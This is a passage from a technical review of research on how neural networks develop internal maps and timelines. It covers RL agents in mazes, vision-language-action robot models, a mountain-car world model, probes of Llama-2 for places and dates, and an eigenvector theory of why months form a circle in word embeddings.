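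The causal test is stronger evidence. The agent normally took about 250 steps to settle on a good route, but only about 50 when Jin and Jia inserted the hidden state from the best route. The number stayed near 50 when they kept only the dimensions most correlated with the path images and randomized the rest, and returned to about 250 when they randomized those dimensions instead. The network evidently uses the information in these dimensions, but as with the transplanted memories, information about a good route would be enough to produce the effect.

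Jin and Jia's analyses show that the agent learned and used something about each maze, but they don't separate the effect of interacting with the maze from the effect of the observations that interaction produced. Separating the two would require training a network on the same observations without letting it choose the moves.

### Exploring a maze or heading for the water

In *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) varied how the agent chose its moves while keeping the network and its objective fixed. Their maze is a tree of 127 nodes whose paths split in two at every junction, ending in 64 dead ends, one of which has water. The agent can go left, right or back where the maze allows it.

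In this study, the network receives the current node and the chosen action, and learns to predict the next node and whether there will be a reward there. Reward therefore influences the network mainly through the agent's moves, which determine the training data. In exploratory mode, the agent favours moves that it expects to be informative. In reward-driven mode, it heads for places where it predicts water. At each step, it switches from exploratory to reward-driven mode with probability p, and after finding the water it must explore for seven steps.

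The purely exploratory agents, with p = 0, learned the maze's transitions best. Agents with p between about 0.025 and 0.05 reached the water fastest. Agents with higher values did worse on both measures, because they relied on inaccurate predictions of where the water was and didn't see enough of the maze to correct them.

Shilova and colleagues compared the latent spaces using three measures. All of them use the 16-dimensional latent state z that the network predicts before each move, and two apply to stretches of the agent's path that lead only outward from the entrance or only back towards it. For a stretch with latent states z₁ to z_L at depths d₁ to d_L, spatial alignment is

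ρ = |Spearman(PC₁(z₁, …, z_L), (d₁, …, d_L))|,

the strength of the rank correlation between depth and position along the first principal component. Transition consistency is the share of a latent state's k nearest neighbours that belong to moves in the same direction, outward or inward:

C_i = (number of the k neighbours with the same direction as i) / k.

Tortuosity is the length of the path through latent space divided by the straight-line distance between its ends:

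τ = (‖z₂ − z₁‖ + … + ‖z_L − z_L−1‖) / ‖z_L − z₁‖.

The ratio of a path's length in the network's representation to the straight-line distance between its ends is 1 for a straight path. For a walk halfway around the ring of eight rooms, the ratio would be 1.53 if the network represented the rooms as a ring, 3.70 if it represented them as a star, and 4 if it gave each room a separate axis.

Across 30 training runs per setting, the exploratory agents had higher alignment, higher consistency and lower tortuosity. However, high alignment and consistency are fairly easy to achieve. On an outward stretch, depth increases with every move, so any latent state that drifts steadily in one direction will have high alignment, and even a random walk usually would. Consistency could simply reflect the action the network receives as input, because "back" always leads inward and the other two actions always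 lead outward.

Tortuosity captures more about a path's shape, but only along one stretch at a time. None of the measures compares the distance between two branches in latent space with the number of moves between them, and in DreamerV1's mazes the two didn't reliably match. The study therefore shows that exploration made the latent paths smoother and more orderly, but not that they form a metric map.

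Each action in this maze has a fixed result regardless of p, so the difference between the agents must come from which transitions they experienced and how often. The same is probably true of the difference between the transformers trained on random taxi rides and those trained on shortest paths.

Shilova and colleagues also trained the same network on the recorded paths of real mice in a maze with this layout. Networks trained on mice that spread their visits more evenly over the maze had more orderly latent spaces on all three measures. This is only a correlation, since nobody controlled how much the mice explored. The mice chose the moves these networks learned from, so a network doesn't have to choose its own moves to develop this kind of order, though these networks did receive a record of each action.

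### A light cone in a planner

In *Spacetime Emergence in the Memory of a Learning Agent*, LeMaitre and Perche (2026) extended the question from space to spacetime. They simulated two quantum detectors that interact briefly with the same field. One interaction is fixed at the origin, and the agent chooses the place x and time t of the other. The choices form a 301 by 301 grid, with x and t both running from −10 to 10, and the agent can move to any of the eight neighbouring cells. Each cell is a separate run of the experiment, so the agent can move backwards in t as easily as forwards.

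The reward depends on the mutual information between the detectors, which measures how strongly their final states are related. It is highest at the origin, the agent's goal, but also has ridges along the diagonals x = t and x = −t, because the field carries disturbances at the speed of light. In units where that speed is 1, a disturbance travels a distance t in time t, so the two diagonals are the light cone, the events that a light signal could connect to the origin.

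The agent's network encodes x and t as 20 numbers, predicts how each move would change them, and predicts the resulting reward. A planner then picks the move with the highest predicted reward. LeMaitre and Perche trained five agents, and all five reached the origin in every test, taking about 104 steps on average. The shortest routes from random cells average about 100 steps, so the agents mostly headed straight for the origin, which doesn't require any knowledge of the light cone.

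To recover the cone, LeMaitre and Perche averaged the planner's scores over the five agents and combined the scores for the eight moves into one number per cell. They kept the cells that scored higher than at least 70% of their neighbours. From these they took at most one point on each side of the origin for each value of t, and fitted the equation

g_tt Δt² + 2g_tx Δt Δx + g_xx Δx² = 0.

The coefficients are the components of the metric, which determines intervals of time and distance. In flat spacetime they are −1, 0 and 1, and the equation reduces to Δx = ±Δt. Multiplying all three by the same number leaves the solutions unchanged, so a light cone fixes the metric only up to a scale factor. It determines which events light can connect, but not the lengths or durations between events. LeMaitre and Perche therefore set g_xx to 1. They found that g_tt was about −0.99988 and g_tx was almost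 zero, which gives slopes of

Δx/Δt = ±√0.99988 ≈ ±0.99994,

compared with ±1 for light.

The agent receives the pair (x, t) as input, so it didn't have to discover that its world has two dimensions. Training also includes a decoder that has to reconstruct this pair from the latent state. The grid's dimensions, its spacing and which cells are neighbours were therefore available from the start. The agent had to learn how the reward varies across the grid, and the true reward already has the diagonal ridges. Since the planner looks only one step ahead, its scores are predicted rewards. The experiment shows that the network learned the reward accurately enough to preserve its causal structure.

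The precision of the slopes is also less impressive than it looks. Because x and t have the same spacing, the light cone runs along the grid's diagonals, and picking the cells on the ridge gives a slope of exactly 1. A one-cell error 100 rows from the origin would change the slope by 0.01. LeMaitre and Perche caution that the small deviation from 1 does not estimate statistical uncertainty, and they call for tests in other coordinates. Unequal spacing for x and t would make the test harder, because the cone would not follow the diagonals.

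They also acknowledge that the agent doesn't store the metric itself, which they extracted with tools that assume a light cone centred on the origin. Each of the agent's moves has the same effect on x and t everywhere on the grid. These effects contain no information about the cone, which comes entirely from the reward.

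## Robot policies and models that output physical actions

The agents trained by reward chose from a few discrete moves, such as a step or a turn. A robot arm can set each joint to any angle within its range, and its controller has to turn camera images into joint movements. Many recent controllers learn this by imitating demonstrations, which requires them to predict what the demonstrator would do next but not what the robot will see afterwards.

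### From images and instructions to movements

A vision-language-action model joins a pretrained network for images and text to a component that outputs motor commands. According to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), this component is often a separate module, the action expert, that uses the pretrained network's activations. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines the internal geometry of one such model, MolmoBot.

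MolmoBot's vision-language network receives an instruction, such as "pick up the mug", and images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera. It has to infer the arm's position from the images because only the action expert receives the joint angles. Each of the action expert's 36 layers also reads from the matching layer of the vision-language network. The action expert generates the next 16 commands by flow matching, which starts with random numbers and refines them in ten steps. The robot carries out eight of the commands before the model computes new ones.

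*MolmoB0T* (2026) introduced MolmoBot, a model trained on 1.7 million simulated demonstrations. Scripted planners produced the demonstrations by working through fixed phases, such as grasping, lifting and placing. On real robots, MolmoBot succeeded in 79.2% of pick-and-place trials.

### The path that one variable traces

In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues studied whether a linear function can separate features that matter for action. However, a successful linear probe does not determine the shape of the representation. Suppose a network represents a quantity t as (t, cos t, sin t). A probe can read t exactly from the first coordinate, but the points form a helix. The direction of the helix changes as t increases, so adding a fixed vector to a point usually moves it off the helix.

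*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* therefore defines the geometry of a variable by what happens when only that variable changes. If a is the activation vector, zᵢ the variable, and c the values of all the other variables, the path is

φᵢ(v; c) = average of a, given zᵢ = v and the other variables fixed at c.

The researchers estimated such paths in three ways. In a controlled sweep, they turned the simulated wrist through its range while keeping everything else fixed, and recorded the activations at each angle. In teleport experiments, they moved the target object to as many as 16 places in each of 906 scenes, or moved both the arm and the object. They also used natural rollouts, in which MolmoBot controls the arm.

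Only the sweeps follow the definition closely. Teleporting an object changes its distance and direction together, and in a natural rollout a closed gripper is usually also near the object. Separating the variables in teleportation and rollout data requires further tests.

### Position and the two codes for distance

The gripper's position and the target's position each occupied three dimensions of the vision-language network. On houses left out of the fit, linear probes had an R² of 0.92 for the gripper and 0.75 for the target. Part of the target's score came from differences in table height between scenes. Within a scene, its R² was 0.57.

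Straight movements of the gripper produced nearly straight paths in its three-dimensional subspace. This largely follows from the probe's accuracy, because the subspace was chosen as the one from which the probe reads position. The lengths of the movements are more informative. A rotation with one scale fitted the displacements well, so a centimetre upwards and a centimetre sideways changed the activations by similar amounts. No such comparison between directions was made for the simulated arm. In MolmoBot's action expert, the map of gripper positions was stretched unevenly. A general linear map predicted displacements with a relative error of 0.04, compared with 0.29 for a rotation with one scale.

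The network encoded the distance between gripper and target, a single number, in two nearly perpendicular codes, one for near distances and one for far. One probe was fitted to distances below 15 centimetres and another to distances from 15 to 70 centimetres. Removing the direction used by the far probe, fitting a new far probe to what remained, and repeating this up to 32 times reduced the R² for far distances from 0.84 to nearly zero, while the R² for near distances was still 0.71. Removing the near directions instead mainly reduced the R² for near distances.

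They also fitted two probes to all the data, treating every distance outside a probe's range as 15 centimetres. The cosine between the two probes' directions was 0.04. On artificial activations with a single code for distance, the same procedure gave 0.95, so the procedure doesn't create the separation. However, two copies of the same probe, fitted to different halves of the houses, had a cosine of only about 0.23, so individual probe directions are noisy. The removal experiment is stronger evidence.

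The researchers suggest that a single direction with limited precision can't easily cover the whole approach and also resolve the last centimetre, but they didn't test this by varying the precision. Near and far objects look different, especially to the wrist camera, so different visual cues could produce the same split.

### A pause that looks like the next phase

A classifier used the action expert's activations to identify whether the robot was reaching, grasping, transporting or placing an object, with an average accuracy of 92% across the four phases, compared with 25% by chance. MolmoBot doesn't receive its previous actions or a clock, but after the first query it receives two images from each camera, taken eight steps apart.

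The researchers tested whether the model inferred the phase from motion by replacing the earlier images with copies of the current ones, which made the scene appear to have stopped. During reaching, this shifted the classifier's output towards grasping. The share of steps with a command to close the gripper rose by 43 percentage points during reaching and fell by 68 points during placing. The apparent pause therefore made the model more likely to issue the gripper command that normally comes next.

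The researchers suspect that the arm usually stops in the demonstrations when the gripper opens or closes. The procedure in *MolmoB0T* supports this, because the planner holds the arm still briefly after each gripper command so the grasp can settle. If this is right, the model learned from the demonstrator's habit that a still arm predicts a gripper command, which is different from learning that an action reliably changes the camera image.

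### An estimate of the wrist angle

A probe that reads the wrist angle could be reading the model's estimate of the current angle, which the study calls a belief, or the angle the model is about to command, which it calls an action. The two angles are usually close, so the probe could be equally accurate in either case. Editing the activations can distinguish them. Changing a command should shift the movement in the same direction as the edit, while changing an estimate should shift it in the opposite direction, because the model would correct for an error that doesn't exist.

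The wrist joint turns from −172.8 to 172.8 degrees. Its two end positions are physically only 14.4 degrees apart, but their activations in layer 9 of the action expert were far apart, at the ends of an open arc. The study attributes the arc to the joint's limits and to the input, a raw joint angle that doesn't wrap around.

The vision-language network helps separate these explanations. It learned from the same arm with the same limits but received only images. Its trace of the wrist angle was much weaker, yet the two ends of the sweep lay close together. When the simulated joint was forced past its limit through a full turn, the images and this network's activations returned to their starting state, but the action expert's activations did not. Joint limits alone therefore don't explain the arc, and the raw reading is probably the more direct cause. The angle could also be read linearly from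 the action expert's input, so finding it inside the action expert is trivial by the criteria of Li and colleagues.

To edit the angle, the researchers trained an autoencoder that represents rotation as a point on a circle. They encoded the current activation, rotated the resulting point by the desired angle, and decoded both the rotated and unrotated points. They then subtracted the unrotated output from the rotated one and added the difference to the activation. This lets the edit follow the curve of the arc, which a fixed vector can't do.

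Suppose the wrist is at 30 degrees, which is also the right angle for the grasp. An edit of +20 degrees changes the action expert's estimate to 50 degrees, although the wrist hasn't moved. The model then issues commands that turn the wrist from 30 towards 10 degrees. If the edit is still applied when the wrist reaches 10 degrees, the estimate is 30, and the model has no further error to correct.

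The observed movements went in this direction. After a single edit, the next commands turned the wrist about 0.33 degrees the opposite way for every degree written. When the researchers renewed the edit at every query for 32 steps, the wrist turned the opposite way by 1.0 to 1.3 times the written angle. A complete correction would give 1.0, so the simple account doesn't explain the higher values. The samples were small, with seven scenes for the single edits and six for the repeated ones.

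For this type of arm, MolmoBot commands absolute joint angles instead of changes in angle. A command to go to 30 degrees would be right wherever the wrist was, so a wrong estimate of its current angle wouldn't by itself require a correction. The experiment shows that changing the encoded angle moves the wrist the opposite way, but not how the action expert arrives at those commands.

### A command to open or close the gripper

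To study gripper control, the researchers searched for vectors that, when added to the action expert's activations, would reverse the gripper command while keeping the other joints still. At layer 32, one principal component accounted for about 70% of the variation among these vectors. Moving the activations along that component alone reversed the command but also disturbed the arm, and avoiding this took more components. Gripper control was therefore close to one-dimensional, but not completely separate from arm control.

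The search rewarded edits that reversed the gripper command, so its success doesn't show that it found the model's usual representation of that command. The edits at layer 32 are better evidence because they pointed from the cluster of open-gripper activations towards the closed-gripper cluster, or the reverse, although the search didn't use the clusters. Edits at layer 9 could also reverse the command, but they didn't point from one cluster to the other. The researchers read the resulting commands without carrying them out, whereas the continued wrist edits affected a moving simulated arm.

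The same search in the vision-language network found that a probe could predict the gripper command with an R² of 0.86 by layer 20, and the command remained readable in later layers. By layer 28, however, the edits reversed the command no more often than a control edit did.

A feature's label can be a poor guide to its effect. In a demonstration from *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, researchers zeroed features associated with "open" while a robot was supposed to open the middle drawer. The robot still opened a drawer, but it was the bottom one.

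### The same variables on real robots

Part of the analysis was repeated on recordings from real robots, using MolmoBot and two other models, π0.5 and MolmoAct2. All three showed the split between near and far distance, here measured to the place where the gripper later closed. The nearly one-dimensional pattern in the gripper edits was less pronounced in MolmoAct2, where the main component accounted for only 31% of the variance, compared with 59% in π0.5.

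Both additional models also showed an open arc as a real wrist turned. The wrist turned only 163 degrees, and less than half of a perfect circle would also look like an open arc, so this result can't show whether the full representation closes. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* also acknowledges that the models look similar partly because the researchers fitted the coordinates in each one to the same labels.

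### A car on a curve

In the mountain-car task, a car in a valley has to build up speed before it can climb the hill. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a network to predict the next image from the current image and an action (accelerate left, accelerate right or do nothing). An encoder turns the image into 64 numbers, a recurrent layer combines these with the action and its memory of earlier steps, and a decoder outputs the change in the image. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, says the training actions were random, so the network learned how the car moves without the car having to reach the top.

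The encoder's activations formed a curve on which nearby car positions mostly had nearby activations. A linear probe recovered position with an R² of about 0.95, although the curve bent so far that the wall at one end of the track and the goal near the other also had nearby activations. Wurgaft and colleagues attribute this to the distinctive appearance of both places. The effects of actions don't explain it, because no action moves the car directly between them.

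A probe also recovered velocity with an R² of about 0.90, even though the encoder receives one image at a time. Velocity may have been partly predictable from position because of how the car was driven in the test data.

The researchers then changed the activations in 20 steps to move the car from position −0.4 to position 0.4. When the steps followed the curve, the predicted images showed the car moving smoothly up the hill. When they followed a straight line, the intermediate images were blurred or showed the car in an ambiguous place before it jumped to its destination. Goodfire explains that some straight lines pass through empty regions, where the output becomes garbled, while others cross another part of the curve and make the car appear at the corresponding position.

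These images are stronger evidence than the reported 0.99 correlation between distances along the curve and distances in the model's "behaviour". The researchers calculated behaviour in this experiment from each activation's distance from points on the curve, so much of the agreement was built in.

### The missing training comparison

None of these studies trained the same model again with the link between actions and observations broken, as Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz did with their simulated arm. Wurgaft and colleagues say they didn't study where the geometry comes from, and the MolmoBot research examined a model that was already trained.

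In the mountain-car images, neighbouring positions look alike and follow each other in time. Either regularity could produce an ordered curve without reliable actions. Scrambling only the action labels would preserve both regularities, as in the ring of rooms.

MolmoBot's vision-language network was trained on images and text before it was trained on robot demonstrations, and *MolmoB0T* reports that the vision encoder stayed fixed during the robot training. Some of the position code may therefore come from the earlier training. Running the original network on the same scenes would show how much.

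Randomizing the effects of actions in the demonstrations would be harder, because a planner whose commands had random results could rarely complete the task. Replacing the recorded commands with random ones would preserve the images but leave the action expert with nothing useful to predict. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz's grid that moved during transitions had the same problem.

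## Maps and timelines in language models trained on text

The robot policies and the mountain-car network learned from recordings of actions, whereas a language model trained only on text has at most read descriptions of actions. If such a model still represents cities as a map, then a network can develop spatial geometry without acting or observing the effects of actions.

### Places and dates in Llama-2

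Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of places and events through Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name and fitted linear probes at every layer. Three of their datasets cover places in the world, the United States and New York City. The other three cover the death dates of historical figures from the past 3,000 years, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the publication dates of *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020.

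Besides R², they report a proximity error. For a given city, this is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to the city's true position than the city's own prediction is. A perfect probe scores 0 and random guessing scores 0.5. They also withheld whole blocks of data from the probe, such as one country, one US state or one century at a time.

| Dataset | Names | R², 7B model | R², 70B model | Proximity error, 70B | Same, block withheld |
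|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films, books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Probe scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Pythia models did clearly worse, probably because they were trained on 300 billion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for Llama-2. Nonlinear probes were hardly better than linear ones. Asking for the coordinates in the prompt made little difference, but adding ten random tokens before a name lowered the scores.

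When a country was withheld from the probe's training data, so that the probe couldn't rely on country membership alone, the error more than doubled. The probe usually placed the country in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark read this as weak evidence that the model has its own map, and that the probe has to memorize how to convert it into latitude and longitude. The evidence is weaker still for New York neighbourhoods, where the error with a borough withheld was close to chance.

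Withholding a century from the probe's training data barely changed its error for historical figures. This may be partly because the gap is narrow and the probe was trained on the centuries on either side.

The probes also mostly worked on kinds of place they weren't trained on. Leaving one kind, such as natural landmarks, out of the training data raised the average error on the world dataset from 0.113 to 0.147. The model therefore seems to represent the locations of different kinds of place, such as cities and lakes, in related ways.

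### Testing whether the model uses its map

To find out whether the model uses the coordinates the probes recover, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe. They found one in Llama-2-7B whose activity correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They then gave the model a sentence about a famous work, ending in "was written in 19", and fixed the neuron at different values. In all three examples, this changed the decade the model predicted.

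They also silenced neurons that respond to location. Silencing one neuron caused the largest errors where the next word was "Europe", as in a sentence about Mount Etna being one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. Silencing another caused the largest errors in descriptions of local climates. These examples come from the ten passages most affected by silencing each neuron, so they show what the neuron can contribute but not how much the model normally depends on it.

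Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, edited how GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, represented the locations of cities. The model completed sentences saying that a city "is located in the country of". At layer 12, they changed the city's activations in 80 small steps, each chosen to move the probe's estimate closer to the city's true coordinates or further from them.

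Moving the reading closer raised accuracy by only 0.0018, while moving it away reduced accuracy by about 0.5, to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best, so better coordinates couldn't help much. But the two edits may also differ in size. Steps that reduce an error tend to shrink as the error does, whereas steps that increase it can keep growing until the activations no longer resemble anything the model would produce. This makes the large drop hard to interpret without comparing it to the effect of an equally large change in a random direction, which they don't report for this task.

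A more specific test gave a smaller effect. Chen and colleagues trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer, then edited Tokyo's activations towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change its answer. General damage to the activations wouldn't explain why the scores moved in the geographically correct direction. But the classifier is not part of GPT-Neo, so this is only indirect evidence about how GPT-Neo produces its answers.

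### Ordering texts by date without a probe

A probe trained on thousands of labelled places might find a map even if the model represents it only weakly. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, used only a handful of labels with commercial embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. To make a time axis, they took a few pairs of texts, one late and one early, and added up the differences between their vectors. A text's score is the cosine of the angle between its vector and this axis.

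An axis built from three pairs of State of the Union addresses was used to order the addresses from 1988 to 2019. Its rank correlation with the true dates (Kendall's τ) was 0.79 for one model and 0.59 for another. A τ of 0.79 means that about 90% of all pairs were in the right order. The same method was tested on more than five years of newspaper articles, with each day's articles averaged into one vector. The axis ordered the days between its examples well but failed on days outside that range, and axes built from nearby dates worked better than one for the whole period.

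Feuerstein and colleagues conclude that the axis reflects gradual changes in content, not an abstract quantity of time. A newspaper's subjects change over time, so articles published close together resemble each other whether or not the model represents dates. In preliminary tests, the signal remained when they masked years, events and people's names, but gradual changes in the remaining words could still explain it.

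This explanation is less plausible for place names, because the text contains only the name. Feuerstein and colleagues used two pairs of places for each axis and obtained linear correlations of 0.94 with longitude and 0.80 with latitude. Some places were placed far from their true positions, including the Statue of Liberty, which has replicas around the world.

They also tested whether longitude closes into a loop. For cities from Tokyo eastwards across the Pacific to Manhattan, τ was 0.85. If the model stored longitude on a straight line from −180 to 180 degrees, the groups of cities on either side of the date line would swap places, and τ would be about zero or negative. The result is evidence against a straight line, but a curve that bends without closing could also produce it. None of these experiments tests whether a model uses the axis.

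### What word counts already contain

Researchers had recovered maps from text long before large language models. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2009 study in which Louwerse and Zwaan approximately recovered the relative positions of cities from how often their names occur together. In 2012, Louwerse and Benesh reported that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of the fictional Middle-earth. According to Gurnee and Tegmark, the earlier studies covered at most a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. Still, those studies raise the possibility that the maps in language models are a by-product of word counts.

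Karkada and colleagues turned this possibility into a mathematical theory. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j occur in the same short stretch of text, and let P_i and P_j be their separate frequencies. The theory uses the quantity

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j) ≈ log(P_ij / P_i P_j),

which is positive if the two words occur together more often than chance. Simple word-embedding models such as word2vec give each word a vector and adjust the vectors until the inner product of any two approximates M_ij. With d dimensions, they end up using the d leading eigenvectors of the table M. A word's coordinate along each one is its entry in that eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue's size.

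### Why the months form a circle

We number the months from 0 to 11 and assume that M_ij depends only on how many months apart i and j are in the calendar, writing c(s) for its value at a separation of s months. January and March are then related as strongly as June and August, or December and February. Each row of the 12 by 12 table is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front, which makes the table a circulant matrix.

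To find its eigenvectors, multiply the table by a wave that goes round once a year, with the value cos(30°j) for month j. Row i of the result is

Σ c(s) cos(30°(i + s)) = [Σ c(s) cos(30°s)] · cos(30°i),

where the sum runs over all twelve separations. The step uses cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. The sine terms cancel because a month s places ahead is as strongly related as one s places behind. The result is the original wave multiplied by the number in brackets, so the wave is an eigenvector and the number, λ₁, is its eigenvalue. The same calculation works for sin(30°j) and gives the same λ₁. Month j therefore has the coordinates

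√(λ₁/6) · (cos 30°j, sin 30°j),

and the twelve months lie on a circle in calendar order.

Waves with two or more cycles a year are also eigenvectors. The circle dominates if its eigenvalue, λ₁, is the largest, which depends on c. Suppose the relation has strength 6 for a month with itself and falls by 1 with each month of separation, reaching 0 for months half a year apart. Then λ₁ is about 14.9, while the waves with three and five cycles have eigenvalues of 2 and 1.1, and those with two, four and six cycles have eigenvalues of 0. The constant pattern has an eigenvalue of 36, but subtracting the average removes it. The circle then accounts for 83% of the remaining variance.

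Besides symmetry, this order and the resulting circle require the relation between months to weaken as they get further apart, as it does in real text. If months five apart were the most strongly related, the wave with five cycles would dominate and the months would form a twelve-pointed star, as the ring of eight rooms could form an eight-pointed one. Karkada and colleagues found that exponential decay describes the counts well for both months and years in Wikipedia, and that the predicted circle matches both word embeddings and the internal activations of a large language model.

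### Why years bend and maps curve

Years don't wrap round, so the first year in a span has neighbours on only one side, and the table of relations between years is no longer circulant. Karkada and colleagues solved this case exactly for a span from x = −1 to x = 1, where the relation between two years is exp(−|x − x′|/σ). The coordinates are still waves, alternately sines and cosines, but the ends of the span shift the wavelengths.

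With σ = 2, for example, the first coordinate is proportional to sin(1.84x) and the second follows cos(3.19x), apart from a constant. The first rises almost all the way from the earliest year to the latest. The second is high in the middle of the span and low at both ends, so the years form an arch. Diaconis and colleagues derived the same horseshoe for members of Congress, so the arch alone is not specific to time. Further coordinates oscillate faster with smaller amplitudes, which adds ripples to the curve.

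The arch may also explain why Feuerstein and colleagues' time axes failed outside their examples. A straight line through two points on a curve puts the points between them in order, but the curve turns away from the line beyond those two points.

For a map, the relation between two places depends on the two-dimensional distance between them. On a roughly rectangular region, the leading patterns are one slow wave from east to west and another from north to south, which together give a recognizable map. The next patterns separate, for example, the middle of the region from its edges. These patterns add no intrinsic dimension, because a place's latitude and longitude determine its value on them, but they bend the map into a curved sheet in the larger space.

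The 48 contiguous US states are too unevenly spaced for an exact formula, so Karkada and colleagues computed the eigenvectors numerically, assuming that the relation between two states depends only on the distance between their centres. These eigenvectors resembled the leading components in word embeddings, text-embedding models and a large language model.

The theory also explains why linear probes work on curved shapes. A probe can read a position x from a set of waves by adding them up with the right weights, as in a Fourier series. For evenly spaced items on a cycle with a relation that fades with distance, the slowest sine wave alone gives an R² of 0.61, the three slowest give 0.83, and the ten slowest give 0.94. A high R² for latitude therefore doesn't mean the model has a straight axis for latitude. This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's results with probes restricted to the leading principal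 components. The probes needed far fewer components to put their predictions in roughly the right order than to predict accurate values.

### Deleting the link between months

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle comes from how often months occur together. They took the table M for 25,000 words of English Wikipedia, erased the entries for every pair of months, and computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. They left out "May", which is also a verb. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products of their vectors came close to the erased entries.

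Other words also carry information about when each month falls in the year. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" occurs more often with "August". Karkada and colleagues erased the co-occurrences between months and could still recover the circle using only the months and a few strongly seasonal words. They couldn't recover it when they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen".

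Their explanation treats the time of year t as a hidden variable. Each word i has its own season t_i and becomes more common around it:

P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − t_i)),

where g is highest at zero and falls off on both sides. Averaged over the year, the rate at which two words occur together depends only on the gap between their seasons, so the table for all seasonal words is circulant too. Its leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Erasing the 144 entries for the months is a disturbance of fixed size, so with enough other words it hardly affects the leading eigenvectors.

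If the vectors had as many dimensions as there are words, they could reproduce the table exactly, including the erased block, and the months' relations to one another would be lost. With fewer dimensions, the model keeps only the patterns that many words share, and these patterns put the months back in a circle.

The test rules out the simplest version of the word-count explanation, in which the circle depends on sentences that name two months. It supports a broader version, in which many words reflect the same season. However, the researchers altered a table of word statistics, not the text used to train a large language model, so for large models the evidence is a close match in shape. The theory also gives each word one fixed vector, whereas a language model's representation of a word depends on context. For example, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle becomes more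 regular from layer to layer.

The theory's account of where the geometry comes from gives no role to the model's own actions. It depends on people writing about nearby places and times together. They may well do so partly because of how they travel and what they do in each season, but this affects the model only through what they write.

### Local facts in a global layout

Word2vec has to compress its table because it can store it only in the vectors. A transformer also has large weight matrices that could serve as a lookup table, so it isn't obvious why it should form a map. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues studied this question with networks that memorize graphs (*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, 2025).

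If every node u in a graph has a vector Φ(u), a network can store the graph's connections in two ways. In associative memory, the vectors are arbitrary, for example all perpendicular, and a matrix W records which nodes are connected. The score for v as a neighbour of u is Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v), which is high only for pairs that occurred in training. In geometric memory, the score is Φ(u)·Φ(v), and the connections are stored in the arrangement of the vectors. Nodes a few steps apart are also close together in this arrangement, even if they never occurred together in training.

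To tell the two apart, Noroozizadeh and colleagues used a graph in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from a central node. The network memorized every connection, one pair of neighbouring nodes at a time, and learned to name the path from the centre to a given end node for 75% of the end nodes. The researchers then tested it on paths to the other 25%.

The first step out from the centre is the hard part. With associative memory, the network has to look up the node before the end node, then the one before that, for up to ten steps, before it writes anything. Learning this should be extremely slow, because a network that gets nine of the ten lookups right still gives a wrong answer and gets no signal that it was close. When earlier researchers put the whole graph in the prompt, transformers failed even on small graphs. But transformers that had memorized the graph named the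 first step for unseen end nodes with up to 100% accuracy, on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. They did so even when their training on paths covered only the first step.

Geometric memory makes the task easy. If all nodes on a path have similar vectors, the network only has to pick the neighbour of the centre whose vector best matches the end node's. The trained vectors had this property, since those of end nodes were closer to that of the first node on their own path than to those of first nodes on other paths. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the vectors so that no such layout could form, the networks failed the task.

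### Why the cause is unclear

The layout also appeared in networks that learned only the individual connections, so the need to find paths didn't create it. Each training example was a node and one of its neighbours, with no action indicating which neighbour comes next. This is similar to the ring of rooms with scrambled action labels, where adjacency alone was enough to recover the ring.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested several other explanations. The networks had enough room to store the connections as a lookup table. By an earlier theoretical result, a network with vectors of about 400 dimensions can store about 160,000 associations, enough for their large graphs. The same small networks also learned the connections by lookup when their vectors were frozen. The map wasn't easier to find either, since on small graphs associative memory formed within two training steps, while the geometric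 layout took about 100. The map is also no more compact than a lookup table. The table grows with the number of connections, which in a graph of separate paths is one fewer than the number of nodes, whereas the map needs hundreds of numbers for every node.

They attribute the shape of the layout to eigenvectors. Let A be the matrix with a 1 for each pair of connected nodes and a 0 elsewhere. Raising A to the power ℓ counts the routes of ℓ steps between any two nodes, and it raises each eigenvalue to the same power. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues therefore dominate over many steps, so vectors built from them hold information about distant nodes.

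In the ring of eight rooms, the sine and cosine that trace the ring have an eigenvalue of 1.41, and those that trace the eight-pointed star have an eigenvalue of −1.41. Vectors whose inner products approximate A can't reproduce a negative eigenvalue, so they form the ring rather than the star. This explanation doesn't depend on what the actions do.

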